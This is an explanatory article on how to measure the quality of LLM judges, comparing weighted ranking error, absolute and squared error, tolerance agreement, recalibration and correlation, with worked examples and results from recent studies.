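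One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". It runs that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Cooper gave it 0, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another critique is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true endorses the moral ones. Cooper gave it 1. A judge that prefers the first critique to the second loses a full point, the largest loss possible. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

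Cooper and colleagues tested 42 models on the 255 positions and 856 pairs usable for ranking. The last column of this selection divides each error by the loss from getting every pair wrong, which is about twice the random judge's error.

| Judge | Weighted error | Share of worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
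| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| Random | 0.173 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 50% |

Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.02, though, so the order among the top few is uncertain. Extended reasoning changed the scores by less than 0.02. Claude Opus 4 improved from 0.099 to 0.094, while Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112.

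A judge that guesses at random gets half the pairs wrong, but it scores 0.173 rather than 0.5 because each mistake is weighted by the reference gap. On a pair with a gap of 0.4, its error is 0.4 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.2. Its expected error over a whole dataset is half the average gap, so the average gap here must be about 0.35. Random guessing would score 0.5 only if every pair had a gap of 1, with one perfect critique and one worthless one.

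Weighted errors from datasets with different spreads are not comparable. If the two critiques in every pair were only 0.1 apart, a random judge's error would be 0.05, which would look better than GPT-5's 0.080. Dividing each dataset's weighted error by its worst possible loss removes this problem, and so does reporting the random judge's error next to the others.

The spread of reference scores also matters within a dataset. Cooper and colleagues note that few of their positions have a good mix of strong and weak critiques and many have only weak ones. Where all the critiques are weak, the gaps are tiny, so a judge loses little by misordering them. Most of the result therefore depends on a minority of the positions, and the effective sample is smaller than 255.

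### A fine-tuned judge, and a change of metric

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, used the same metric to track a judge during training. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, fine-tuned to give its rating as a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning first. Its score was the probability-weighted mean of the ten digits, which rarely produces ties, so the tie rule hardly matters. Training moved the probabilities toward a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised less than large ones.

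Before training, Qwen's weighted error was 0.108 when it answered immediately and 0.100 when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.065 and 0.050 under similar conditions. Opus 4.8 is probably a much better judge than GPT-5 was, but its 0.050 isn't directly comparable to GPT-5's 0.080 because the two figures come from different sets of critiques.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that the fine-tuned model beat the original on all five splits of the data into training and test sets, closing about half of the distance to Opus 4.8. These runs stopped after three passes through the training data, which was too early. On one test set, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes and to 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used fewer critiques. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques,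 so the model had not simply memorised phrases.

Most of the gain came from worthless critiques that the original model had overrated. Ranking a worthless critique above a good one is a large-gap error, so the weighted error falls sharply when a judge stops making it. The fall in error is real, but it could have happened with little or no progress at choosing between two decent critiques. Reporting an unweighted error rate as well would have helped to show whether the judge had improved at that. The dataset also includes some model-written critiques that were added specifically because earlier LLM judges overrated them, so errors of this kind may be more common there than in ordinary use.

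The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. It makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues launched in August 2026 (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The public LMCA score no longer uses the weighted ranking error. According to the research group Epoch AI, it is now the Pearson correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation has a fixed scale on which guessing scores about 0, and it can use positions that have only one critique. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which also uses LMCA, reports the dataset's absolute loss instead.

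### The Bradley-Terry model

Cooper and colleagues chose to weight errors by the gap because it seemed natural. Brocai and Becker reach the same weights from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn many pairwise verdicts into one ranking. The model gives each item a strength and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths, d:

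P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Two equally strong items each win half the time. When their strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger item wins 52.5% of the time, and when they differ by 3, it wins 95.3%. To rank a set of texts, the evaluator collects verdicts and finds the strengths that make those verdicts most probable. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the verdicts' probabilities.

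The ratio of i's chance of winning to j's is e^d, so the logarithms of the two chances differ by d. If a judge flips a verdict, the log-likelihood therefore changes by the size of the strength gap. At a gap of 0.1, a flip changes it very little because the two results are almost equally likely under the model. At a gap of 3, the wrong result is about 20 times less likely than the right one, so a flip is strong evidence that the judge has made an error.

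The weighted pairwise ranking error has a second interpretation if the reference scores are Bradley-Terry strengths. The reference gaps of all the pairs a judge reversed then add up to the log-likelihood it lost compared with a judge that made no errors. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 are not Bradley-Terry strengths, so the match is only approximate for Cooper and colleagues' dataset.

The likelihood measures how surprising an error is, not how much it damages the ranking. If every text is compared with every other text equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the order of their win totals, and any flipped verdict moves one win from one text to another, whatever the gap. Brocai and Becker's argument therefore also depends on the direction of the errors. A text in the middle of the ranking has others close to it in quality on both sides. If the judge is merely unsure about these, undeserved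 losses to the weaker ones and undeserved wins against the stronger ones tend to cancel. Errors between distant texts don't cancel, because the best text can only lose wins through them and the worst can only gain wins, so the two ends of the ranking move toward each other.

The model can also account for differences between judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a number for each judge that measures how well it distinguishes stronger items from weaker ones. Verdicts from judges that do this poorly count for less. The method weights judges instead of pairs and needs no reference, but it assumes that judges' errors are independent. If several judges share a bias, the results may reflect that bias instead of quality.

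### Testing whether large gaps matter more

Brocai and Becker first tested their argument in a simulation. They gave a set of items random strengths and drew the winner of each human comparison using Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then created artificial judges that agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges differed only in how their disagreements were distributed, ranging from spread evenly across all pairs to concentrated on the pairs with the largest gaps. The rankings built from the judges' verdicts matched the true ranking much less well when the disagreements fell on large gaps.

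An agreement rate of 60% is low; several judges in the previous section order well over 80% of pairs correctly. Brocai and Becker found that where the errors fell mattered less as agreement rose, so weighting makes the most difference for mediocre judges. They also found that it mattered less when judges guessed at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with the humans.

The second test used real judges and two collections of real texts: 200 of the school texts that teachers had ranked, and 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. Six small models judged pairs from both collections, seeing each pair in both orders. For each of the 12 combinations of judge and collection, Brocai and Becker measured how often the judge kept its verdict after the swap. They then checked whether this consistency predicted ranking accuracy, which is the correlation between the ranking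 built from the judge's verdicts and the human ranking.

| Consistency measured on | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.559 |
| The quarter of pairs with the smallest reference gaps | 0.245 |
| The quarter of pairs with the largest reference gaps | 0.897 |

On the school texts, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini were consistent about equally often, on 78% and 80% of pairs, but mini's ranking was much better, with a correlation of 0.825 against nano's 0.691. They differed more on the pairs with the largest gaps, where mini was consistent on 96% and nano on 90%. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs and 9% of the closest, yet its ranking correlation was 0.676, almost the same as nano's. Its 46% consistency on the pairs with the largest gaps was enough to sort the texts roughly.

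The correlations are based on only twelve data points, which are not fully independent because the same six models appear twice. Only the correlation for large gaps was statistically significant after Brocai and Becker corrected for testing several measures. The correlation of 0.245 for close pairs is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7, so consistency on those pairs may matter more than the table suggests. The experiment also measured whether judges repeat themselves, not whether they are right, so it only indirectly supports a metric that weights errors. Brocai and Becker recommend reporting results by gap size but don't endorse any particular formula.

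### When close pairs should count in full

The school texts and essays covered a wide range of quality, and the goal was to sort all of them, but developers often want to know something narrower, such as whether a new model is slightly better than the last one. Suppose that in the running example, system X wrote A and D, system Y wrote B and E, and system Z wrote C and F. Their average reference scores are 6, 5 and 1.5. Swapper gives X an average of 5 and Y an average of 6, so it puts the worse system first. Fooled gives X a 6 and Y a 5, so it is the better judge for choosing between them, even though its weighted error is more than four times Swapper's.

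More data would not necessarily offset Swapper's errors. Random errors on close pairs cancel out, but both of Swapper's errors favour Y. If Y writes longer answers and the judge scores longer answers higher, the errors will keep favouring Y on every new prompt. Brocai and Becker argue that a judge that falls back on length to decide close pairs is still much better than one that gets only the close pairs right. That is true for ranking a varied set of systems, but not for comparing two similar ones, where nearly all the pairs may be close. They accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve, and give leaderboards of the strongest models as an example.

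*RankJudge* handles hard pairs differently. It rates each item's difficulty with a Bradley-Terry model in which a judge beats an item by answering it correctly. The benchmark drops items that all the judges get right or all get wrong, because they don't help to rank the judges. The hardest remaining items are the most useful for separating strong judges, but they are also the most likely to be mislabeled. When the researchers checked 120 items by hand, they found the faulty ones concentrated at the difficult end. They removed the hardest 5%, which barely changed the leaderboard, and gave the rest full weight. Difficulty here depends on how the judges performed rather than on a reference gap, so an item can be hard even when one conversation is clearly worse. But an evaluator worried about unreliable labels can take the same approach, removing the most doubtful items and keeping the other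 hard cases at full weight.

Weighting by the gap protects a judge from small errors in the reference, since a rater who wrongly puts one answer 0.02 above another can add only 0.02 to the judge's error. Large errors in the reference do more harm than they would under a plain count. Suppose that C is a brilliant answer and the rater misread it. Fooled was then right to give it a 9, and its weighted error, the joint worst in the table, comes entirely from the rater's mistake. Under the unweighted count, Fooled would at least have tied with Swapper. Such misreadings are plausible with difficult material, since four experts gave one critique in Cooper and colleagues' dataset overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

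Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest LLM judges. This is a good way to find large errors, but it tends to make those judges look better than they are, because it can catch mistakes that made a good judge look wrong and will miss mistakes that the judges shared.

Weighting by gap size also treats equal gaps as equally meaningful, which Cooper and colleagues found was not quite right for their own ratings. When two raters scored a critique's strength at 0.01 and 0.1, they could usually find a clear reason for the difference by discussing it. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no concrete reason for differences of up to 0.3. A gap of 0.09 between two poor critiques may therefore be better evidence of a real difference than a gap of 0.2 between two middling ones, but it gets less than half the weight.

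If the reference consists only of preferences, it has no gaps to use as weights. With enough comparisons, an evaluator can estimate the gaps by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the human choices, which is how the strengths for the school texts were estimated. But most preference datasets have only a few votes per pair and compare most answers with only one other. Brocai and Becker suggested asking annotators how close each pair is, or treating disagreement among annotators as a sign of closeness. They knew of no systematic study of how well disagreement tracks the gap.

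## Absolute score error and scores within a tolerance

Absolute metrics compare the judge's score for an answer with the reference score for that answer, so they can reveal that all of Lenient's scores are 3 points too high, which ordering metrics can't. They require a pointwise judge and reference scores, but not a second answer to the same prompt.

### Three measures of distance

For each answer, the error e is the judge's score minus the reference score. Over n answers,

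- mean absolute error (MAE) = (sum of |e|) / n
- mean squared error (MSE) = (sum of e²) / n
- within-tolerance accuracy = (number of answers with |e| ≤ t) / n

where t is a distance that the evaluator chooses. With a tolerance of one point, the running example gives these results:

| Judge | MAE | MSE | Within one point | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapper | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6/6 | 0 |
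| Compressed | 0.92 | 1.13 | 4/6 | −0.08 |
| Fooled | 1.17 | 8.17 | 5/6 | +1.17 |
| Constant | 1.83 | 4.50 | 2/6 | −0.17 |
| Lenient | 3.00 | 9.00 | 0/6 | +3.00 |

Constant, which has no information about the answers, beats Lenient on all three metrics. Swapper comes first even though it picks the wrong winner for both prompts.

Fooled's only error, 7 points on answer C, affects each metric differently. It adds 7 to the sum of absolute errors, the same as seven one-point errors would, but 49 to the sum of squared errors. Fooled therefore beats Constant on MAE but loses to it on MSE. Within-tolerance accuracy doesn't depend on how far a score falls outside the tolerance, so Fooled loses one answer out of six, the same as for a miss of 1.5 points. The choice of tolerance can also change the ranking. At a tolerance of 0, Fooled leads with 5/6 and Swapper drops to 2/6.

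None of the three metrics shows whether a judge is too generous or too harsh. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) therefore also reports the mean signed error, the average of e with its sign kept. MSE equals the square of this number plus the variance of the errors. A constant offset of 3 accounts for all of Lenient's MSE of 9 and is easy to remove. The squared mean signed error accounts for only 1.36 of Fooled's MSE of 8.17.

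### Exact agreement, adjacent agreement and chance

Researchers who study automatic essay scoring mostly use short whole-number scales and have names for two tolerances. Exact agreement is the share of essays to which the judge and the human give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the share for which their scores differ by at most one point.

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a language model scored 1,500 student responses from 0 to 4 under six different prompts. With a plain prompt to reason step by step, the model gave 59% of the responses a 2, while human scorers gave a 2 to only 20%. It matched the human score 41% of the time, but was within one point of it 78% of the time, a measure called adjacent agreement. The best prompt described what counts as evidence for each score and included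 scored examples. It reached 70% exact and 94% adjacent agreement, so the difference between the two prompts looks about half as large when measured by adjacent agreement.

Adjacent agreement can hide even more of the difference between good judges. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, tested several 2025 models on school mathematics questions, most of them scored from 0 to 4. GPT-5 matched the human score on 84% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4 on 54%, but their adjacent agreement was 99% and 97%.

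One reason is that adjacent agreement is easy to get by chance on a short scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge that always answers 3 is within one point of 2, 3 and 4. If the raters use every score equally often, chance levels are as follows:

| Points on the scale | Always a middle score: exact | Always a middle score: adjacent | Random score: adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 100% | 78% |
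| 5 | 20% | 60% | 52% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 28% |

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels judges' scores as good or bad in order to predict which judges to trust. It allows no tolerance, because on its three-point scale a tolerance of one would make the middle score always correct. Targets for exact agreement also depend on the length of the scale. Tian and colleagues cite 85% for two-point scales and 60% for six-point scales.

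Chance levels also depend on how the raters use the scale. If they give 40% of answers a 3 and 20% each a 2 and a 4, a judge that always gives a 3 is within one point 80% of the time. If they give only 1s and 5s, the same judge is never within one point. A within-tolerance figure is therefore hard to interpret without the best result a constant score could get on the same data.

MAE and MSE need the same baseline. On a 1 to 5 scale that the raters use evenly, always answering 3 gives an MAE of 1.2. If the raters use only 2, 3 and 4, and use them evenly, always answering 3 gives 0.67. A judge with an MAE of 0.7 would therefore do better than always answering 3 on the first dataset, but slightly worse on the second.

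For squared error, the best constant is the average reference score, and its MSE is the variance of the reference. Tian and colleagues report an established measure that builds in this baseline, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (MSE against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

Estimating the true scores requires more than one human rating, but it lets the measure account for rater error. A perfect judge gets 1, one that always gives the average score gets 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative number. If the reference in the running example is exact, Swapper gets 0.85 and Lenient gets −1.01. GPT-5 got 0.95 on the mathematics questions but only 0.23 on the quality of students' written English.

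Essay researchers more often report quadratic weighted kappa, which uses a different baseline. It divides the judge's MSE by the MSE that would result if the judge's scores were paired with the answers at random, and subtracts the result from 1. Lenient gets 0.50 on this measure and Constant gets 0. Random pairing keeps Lenient's 3-point offset, so the baseline MSE is high too, and Lenient scores above 0 because its own MSE is lower. PRMSE ranks the two judges in the opposite order, and it is the better guide if someone will use the raw scores.

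The grading scale can affect the judge as well as the baseline. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that human and LLM scores agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale.

### What an uncertain judge should report

Suppose a judge can't tell whether the main step in an answer is valid. It thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer deserves 1, a 30% chance that it deserves 6 and a 30% chance that it deserves 9. The best score to report depends on the metric:

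| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 (the mean) | 11.5 | 3.12 | 0% |
| 6 (the median) | 12.7 | 2.90 | 30% |
| 1 (the likeliest score) | 26.7 | 3.90 | 40% |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out general rules for choosing the best score to report under each measure. For squared error, the best report is the mean of the judge's beliefs. The expected squared error equals the variance of those beliefs plus the squared distance between the report and their mean, and only that distance depends on the report. For absolute error, the best report is the median. Raising the report slightly brings it closer to every higher possible score and further from every lower one, so the expected error keeps falling until half the probability lies on each side. For a tolerance, the best report is the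 centre of the window that holds the most probability, and it doesn't matter how far outside the window the other possible scores lie.

Mean absolute error can rank an expert below a forecaster who knows nothing if the expert reports means instead of medians. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. The first knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean for the next day, while the other two each repeated one fixed number. The expert had a mean absolute error of 0.97, against 0.96 for the forecaster who always answered 0.05. The distribution was heavily skewed, so its mean was more than twice its median. When the expert reported medians instead, the error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either announce the metric in advance or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean. A prompt that asks an LLM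 judge for "a score from 1 to 10" doesn't specify a metric or a quantity.

A language model judge normally gives its most likely score. This is the best choice for exact agreement, but *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) shows that it can be a poor one for squared or absolute error. The paper proposes sampling several replies and using them to calculate the best score for the chosen metric. For squared error, this is their average. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on training LLM judges, warns that averaging may not be enough if the model's probabilities come from ordinary fine-tuning. It describes a training method that penalises the squared difference between the model's average score and the reference.

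Averaging scores by their probabilities also makes less difference for judges that write out their reasoning first. Wang and colleagues found that after reasoning, a judge often puts nearly all its probability on one score, so the mean and the most likely score are almost the same.

### When hedging pays

Cooper and colleagues use a simple case to show how squared error rewards caution. Suppose the expert rates every critique either 0 or 1, and the judge guesses the rating correctly 80% of the time, whether it guesses 0 or 1. The judge can report its guess outright or hedge by reporting 0.2 instead of 0 and 0.8 instead of 1.

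| Metric | Reports 0 and 1 | Reports 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Within 0.1 | 80% | 0% |

The bold judge has an error of 0 on 80% of critiques and an error of 1 on the rest, so its squared and absolute errors are both 0.20. The hedging judge is off by 0.2 when it is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong. Its squared error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and its absolute error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. (Cooper and colleagues give 0.17 and 0.83 as the better reports. These are almost as good, with a squared error of 0.161, but 0.2 and 0.8 are the exact optimum.)

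Both judges have the same information and order the critiques identically, but the one that hedges does better on squared error and worse on the other two metrics. The more often a judge is wrong, the more it can reduce its squared error by moving its scores toward the middle, and a weak judge may get its lowest squared error by giving almost everything 0.5.

Whether hedging is a fault depends on how someone uses the scores. Hedged scores are better for estimating a system's quality by averaging. Critiques that the hedging judge scores 0.8 have an average expert rating of 0.8, but so do critiques that the bold judge scores 1. However, someone who uses a threshold of 0.9 to find excellent critiques would never find one with the hedging judge.

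### A custom loss for critiques

Cooper and colleagues wanted an absolute metric alongside their ranking error, both to check whether a judge's 0.9 means what an expert's does and to use the many positions that have only one critique. They therefore defined what they call a custom weighted loss, which uses the detailed ratings as well as the overall score. Besides clarity and correctness, these cover

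- centrality: how important the point under attack is to the position
- strength: how successful the attack is
- dead weight: how much of the critique is irrelevant to criticising the position
- single issue: how far it keeps to one objection.

Write Δ for the absolute difference between the expert's and the judge's rating. If the expert rates the critique's clarity at 0.5 or more,

loss = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

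If the expert rates clarity below 0.5,

loss = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.5 Δclarity

The second formula exists because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably rate its strength or correctness. For such a critique, the judge mainly has to recognise that it is unclear.

The first formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't separate them. Suppose a critique says that approval voting is bad because it fails a test that the critique wrongly treats as essential. One rater might call this a weak attack on the main claim (centrality 1, strength 0.3) and another might call it a strong attack on a side issue (centrality 0.3, strength 1), but the product is 0.3 either way.

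Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia shows how the loss works. Opus gave the bad critique 0.9 overall, 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, and Cooper gave it 0 for all three. They agreed on everything else, including a centrality of 1. The loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The weights are a matter of judgment. A single misreading can count several times because the overall score already reflects the detailed ratings.

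### The judge's prior

Cooper and colleagues also object to absolute metrics, including their own. Two judges could understand none of the critiques and still get very different errors if one gave every critique 0.3 and the other gave every critique 0.6. The average expert rating in the dataset is a little over 0.3, so the first judge's mean squared error would be lower by about 0.09, more than twice the reduction from hedging in the 80% example. The judges differ only in their prior, the score they expect a critique to deserve before reading it, and the dataset should not measure how well a judge guesses that the average critique is poor.

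When the dataset came out in September 2025, only a few frontier models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a judge that always gave the average. Most models did better than chance on the previous section's ranking error, so many could tell good critiques from bad to some extent but used the scale differently from the expert.

When most critiques are worthless, mean absolute error can also favor a judge that misses the few good ones. Suppose a position has nine worthless critiques that deserve 0 and one excellent critique that deserves 1. A judge that gives all ten a 0 has a mean absolute error of 0.10. A judge that gives the excellent critique 1 and the others 0.15 has an error of 0.135, and adding more worthless critiques would widen the gap. Mean squared error correctly favors the second judge, at 0.02 against 0.10, because it weights large misses more heavily.

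The prior matters if the scores go straight into a pass/fail gate or a published average. A wrong prior harms a user of raw scores just as much as a misunderstanding does, though the prior is much easier to fix.

### Recalibration

Recalibration maps a judge's scores onto the reference scale. The evaluator fits a rule that predicts reference scores from judge scores, using a sample of answers that have both, and then applies the rule to new answers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that recalibrating models before ranking them may be necessary for some purposes, so that differences in priors and boldness don't decide the result.

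The simplest rule subtracts the mean signed error, which makes Lenient perfect. A straight line can also change the spread of the scores. Doubling Compressed's scores and subtracting 4 makes Compressed perfect too, and a gate at 6 would then pass only A and B, as it should. The best line lowers Swapper's MSE only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64. It lowers Fooled's from 8.17 to 3.86, but mostly by pulling all the scores toward the average, and C still has the highest score. Nothing can help Constant, because it gives only one score.

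Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how far a straight line goes. The reference was a set of GPT-4 scores from 1 to 5, and the "judge" was a formula that lowered those scores by about 0.7 on average, distorted them along a curve and added noise. These are the mean absolute errors on 200 held-out answers:

| Correction | Fitted on 100 labels | Fitted on 1,500 labels |
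|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Straight line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Flexible curve (a small neural network) | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The linear fit halved the error with 100 labels, and more labels didn't help because a straight line can't fit a curve. The neural network continued to improve, but its results come from a single run. When Morandi repeated the linear fit 50 times with new noise and new splits of the data, the error varied by about 0.02, so the difference between 0.356 and 0.340 means little. A real judge's errors may also be less regular than those produced by a formula. Morandi treats a fitted slope below about 0.3 as a sign that the judge's scores barely track quality and that its prompt needs attention instead, and Fooled's slope is just above that, at 0.31.

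*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 recalibration methods on real judges, using four models and five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. The best methods reduced the median MAE by about a third, to just over 0.5. The median rank correlation with the human scores stayed at 0.494, so recalibration had corrected how the judges used the scale but not which answers they preferred.

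A method can achieve a low MAE by moving every score toward the average, so Subasic and colleagues also measured how closely the spread of scores matched the human one. Their preferred method, quantile matching, replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. It matched the spread best and had nearly the lowest MAE, so it is a good choice when the shape of the distribution matters, such as for estimating how many answers are excellent. Moving scores toward the average is more suitable when the only goal is the lowest squared error.

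Both kinds of recalibration need labels, though not a large number. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, fitting on all the available labels instead of a tenth of them improved the MAE by only 4.3%. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted straight lines for each rubric and found that with fewer than about 40 labelled items, the gain could not be distinguished from zero. Putting the same items into the judge's prompt as examples worked better.

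The labelled answers also have to resemble the ones the judge will score later. On BiGGen Bench, where the criteria change from item to item, none of the 17 methods worked well, probably because no single mapping suits all the criteria. Changing the judge's prompt or the underlying model can also invalidate the mapping.

#### When recalibration merges scores

Isotonic regression is a popular alternative to a straight line. It finds the best-fitting rule that never maps a higher judge score to a lower corrected score, and it assumes nothing else about the shape. Where the average human score falls as the judge score rises, it merges the levels involved. For example, if answers with a judge score of 4 have an average human score of 3.9, and an equal number with a judge score of 5 average 3.7, the rule maps both judge scores to 3.8. It can turn a pair that the judge ordered correctly into a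 tie, but it can't reverse the order.

Recalibration can make a judge worse at ordering answers. In their jury study, Li and colleagues recalibrated ten judges separately on each dataset, which removed much of the difference between scores for good and very good answers. Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s for summary completeness became 4s, and its Kendall's tau on one dataset fell from 0.62 to 0.54. On another dataset, which tested whether answers stuck to their sources, five of the ten judges each ended up giving every answer the same score. Their taus had only been 0.13 to 0.32, but recalibration removed even that ordering information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall tau on this second dataset rose from 0.61 to 0.64, so recalibration did not always hurt.

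Scores can also crowd together when a correction pushes them toward the top of the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three LLMs graded diagnoses more harshly than a panel of medical experts did. Isotonic regression, fitted mainly on 300 expert scores, removed the average difference. But it raised all the scores while the maximum stayed at 5, so the range became narrower. An evaluator who needs both accurate scores and a good ranking can keep both versions, using the recalibrated score for thresholds and averages and the raw score for choosing between answers.

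#### Adding more than the score

A rule that uses only the judge's score can't correct the order of two answers without also reversing other pairs that have the same scores. Using other information about the answers as well can avoid this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds answer length, because LLM judges often favour long answers regardless of quality, and this improved both the ranking and the scores.

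Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a more general version called Bridge. They assume that each answer has a hidden quality score that determines how people rate it. They model the judge's hidden score as a multiple of this score plus a weighted sum of features such as length or sentiment. Bridge estimates the weights from human labels, then subtracts the features' effect from the judge's score. With six judges and two benchmarks, the corrected judgments agreed better with people, and even correcting the scale alone helped.

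Bridge measures the effect of each feature relative to human ratings instead of removing it altogether. People may prefer longer answers too, and removing a preference the judge shares with them would make its scores less accurate.

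## Correlation, and judges that rank well but score badly

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, whatever scale each uses. It depends more on the size of the scores than pairwise accuracy does, but much less than absolute error does. Papers on judges that give graded scores often report several correlations.

*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, is a typical case. Three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. The benchmark's scores had mean Spearman correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with the experts' averages. This is good evidence that the benchmark puts reports in roughly the right order, but the correlations would be the same if every score were 3 points too high.

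### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Write x for the judge's score on an answer, y for the reference score, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages over all the answers. Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator is positive when answers the judge scores above its average also tend to be above average in the reference. The denominator divides out the spread of both sets of scores, so r runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

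Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. The evaluator replaces each score with its position in the order, gives tied scores the average of the positions they share, and computes r. The running example gives these results:

| Judge | Pearson | Spearman | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Compressed | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Swapper | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Fooled | 0.37 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
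| Constant | undefined | undefined | 1.83 |

Lenient has the largest error and a perfect correlation. Pearson correlation subtracts the averages, which removes Lenient's extra 3 points, and divides by the spread, which cancels the halving of Compressed's gaps. It therefore describes how good a judge would be after the best straight-line recalibration. Its square is the share of the reference variance that the best line explains. Swapper's r² is 0.86, so the best line leaves a mean squared error of 0.64, which is the other 14% of the reference variance of 4.47.

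Constant's correlation is undefined because its scores don't vary, which makes the formula 0 divided by 0. Rao and Callison-Burch advise marking such cases as not applicable and reporting the counts, since quietly dropping them or entering a zero would change the average.

The two coefficients differ when the relationship is curved. A judge that squared every reference score would have a Spearman correlation of 1, because the order is unchanged, but a Pearson correlation of 0.98. The coefficients also respond differently to one large mistake. Fooled's only error is its score for C, which lowers its Pearson correlation from 1 to 0.37.

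Both coefficients depend on how much the answers vary in quality. Without the two poor answers, C and F, Swapper's Pearson correlation drops from 0.93 to 0.60. Its scores for the other four answers haven't changed, but the easy contrasts that raised the correlation are gone. Correlations from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the spread of quality is similar.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first filter. It requires a minimum Pearson correlation with human scores, then compares each remaining judge's Cohen's kappa with those of human annotators. Lenient would easily pass the first step but would fail the second, because it never gives an answer the same score as the reference.

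### Why yes/no verdicts have only one correlation

Rao and Callison-Burch explain why the Pearson, Spearman, Kendall's tau-b, phi and Matthews coefficients are equal on yes/no verdicts. Two possible verdicts give only two ranks, so converting verdicts to ranks just replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. This doesn't change the Pearson correlation, so Spearman, which is Pearson computed on ranks, must equal it. Phi is the name for Pearson correlation on yes/no data, and the Matthews coefficient has the same formula.

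Kendall's tau-b looks different because it counts pairs. Suppose that the reference and Lenient both pass answers with a score of 6 or more. The reference passes A and B, and Lenient passes A, B, D and E:

| | Reference passes | Reference fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient passes | 2 | 2 |
| Lenient fails | 0 | 2 |

Lenient puts a pair in the right order when it and the reference both pass one answer and both fail the other, which happens in 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. It reverses a pair when only Lenient passes one answer and only the reference passes the other, which happens in 2 × 0 = 0 pairs. The reference gives the two answers different verdicts in 2 × 4 = 8 pairs, and Lenient does so in 4 × 2 = 8. Tau-b is therefore (4 − 0) / √(8 × 8) = 0.5. Phi is also 0.5 because it combines the same counts in the same way.

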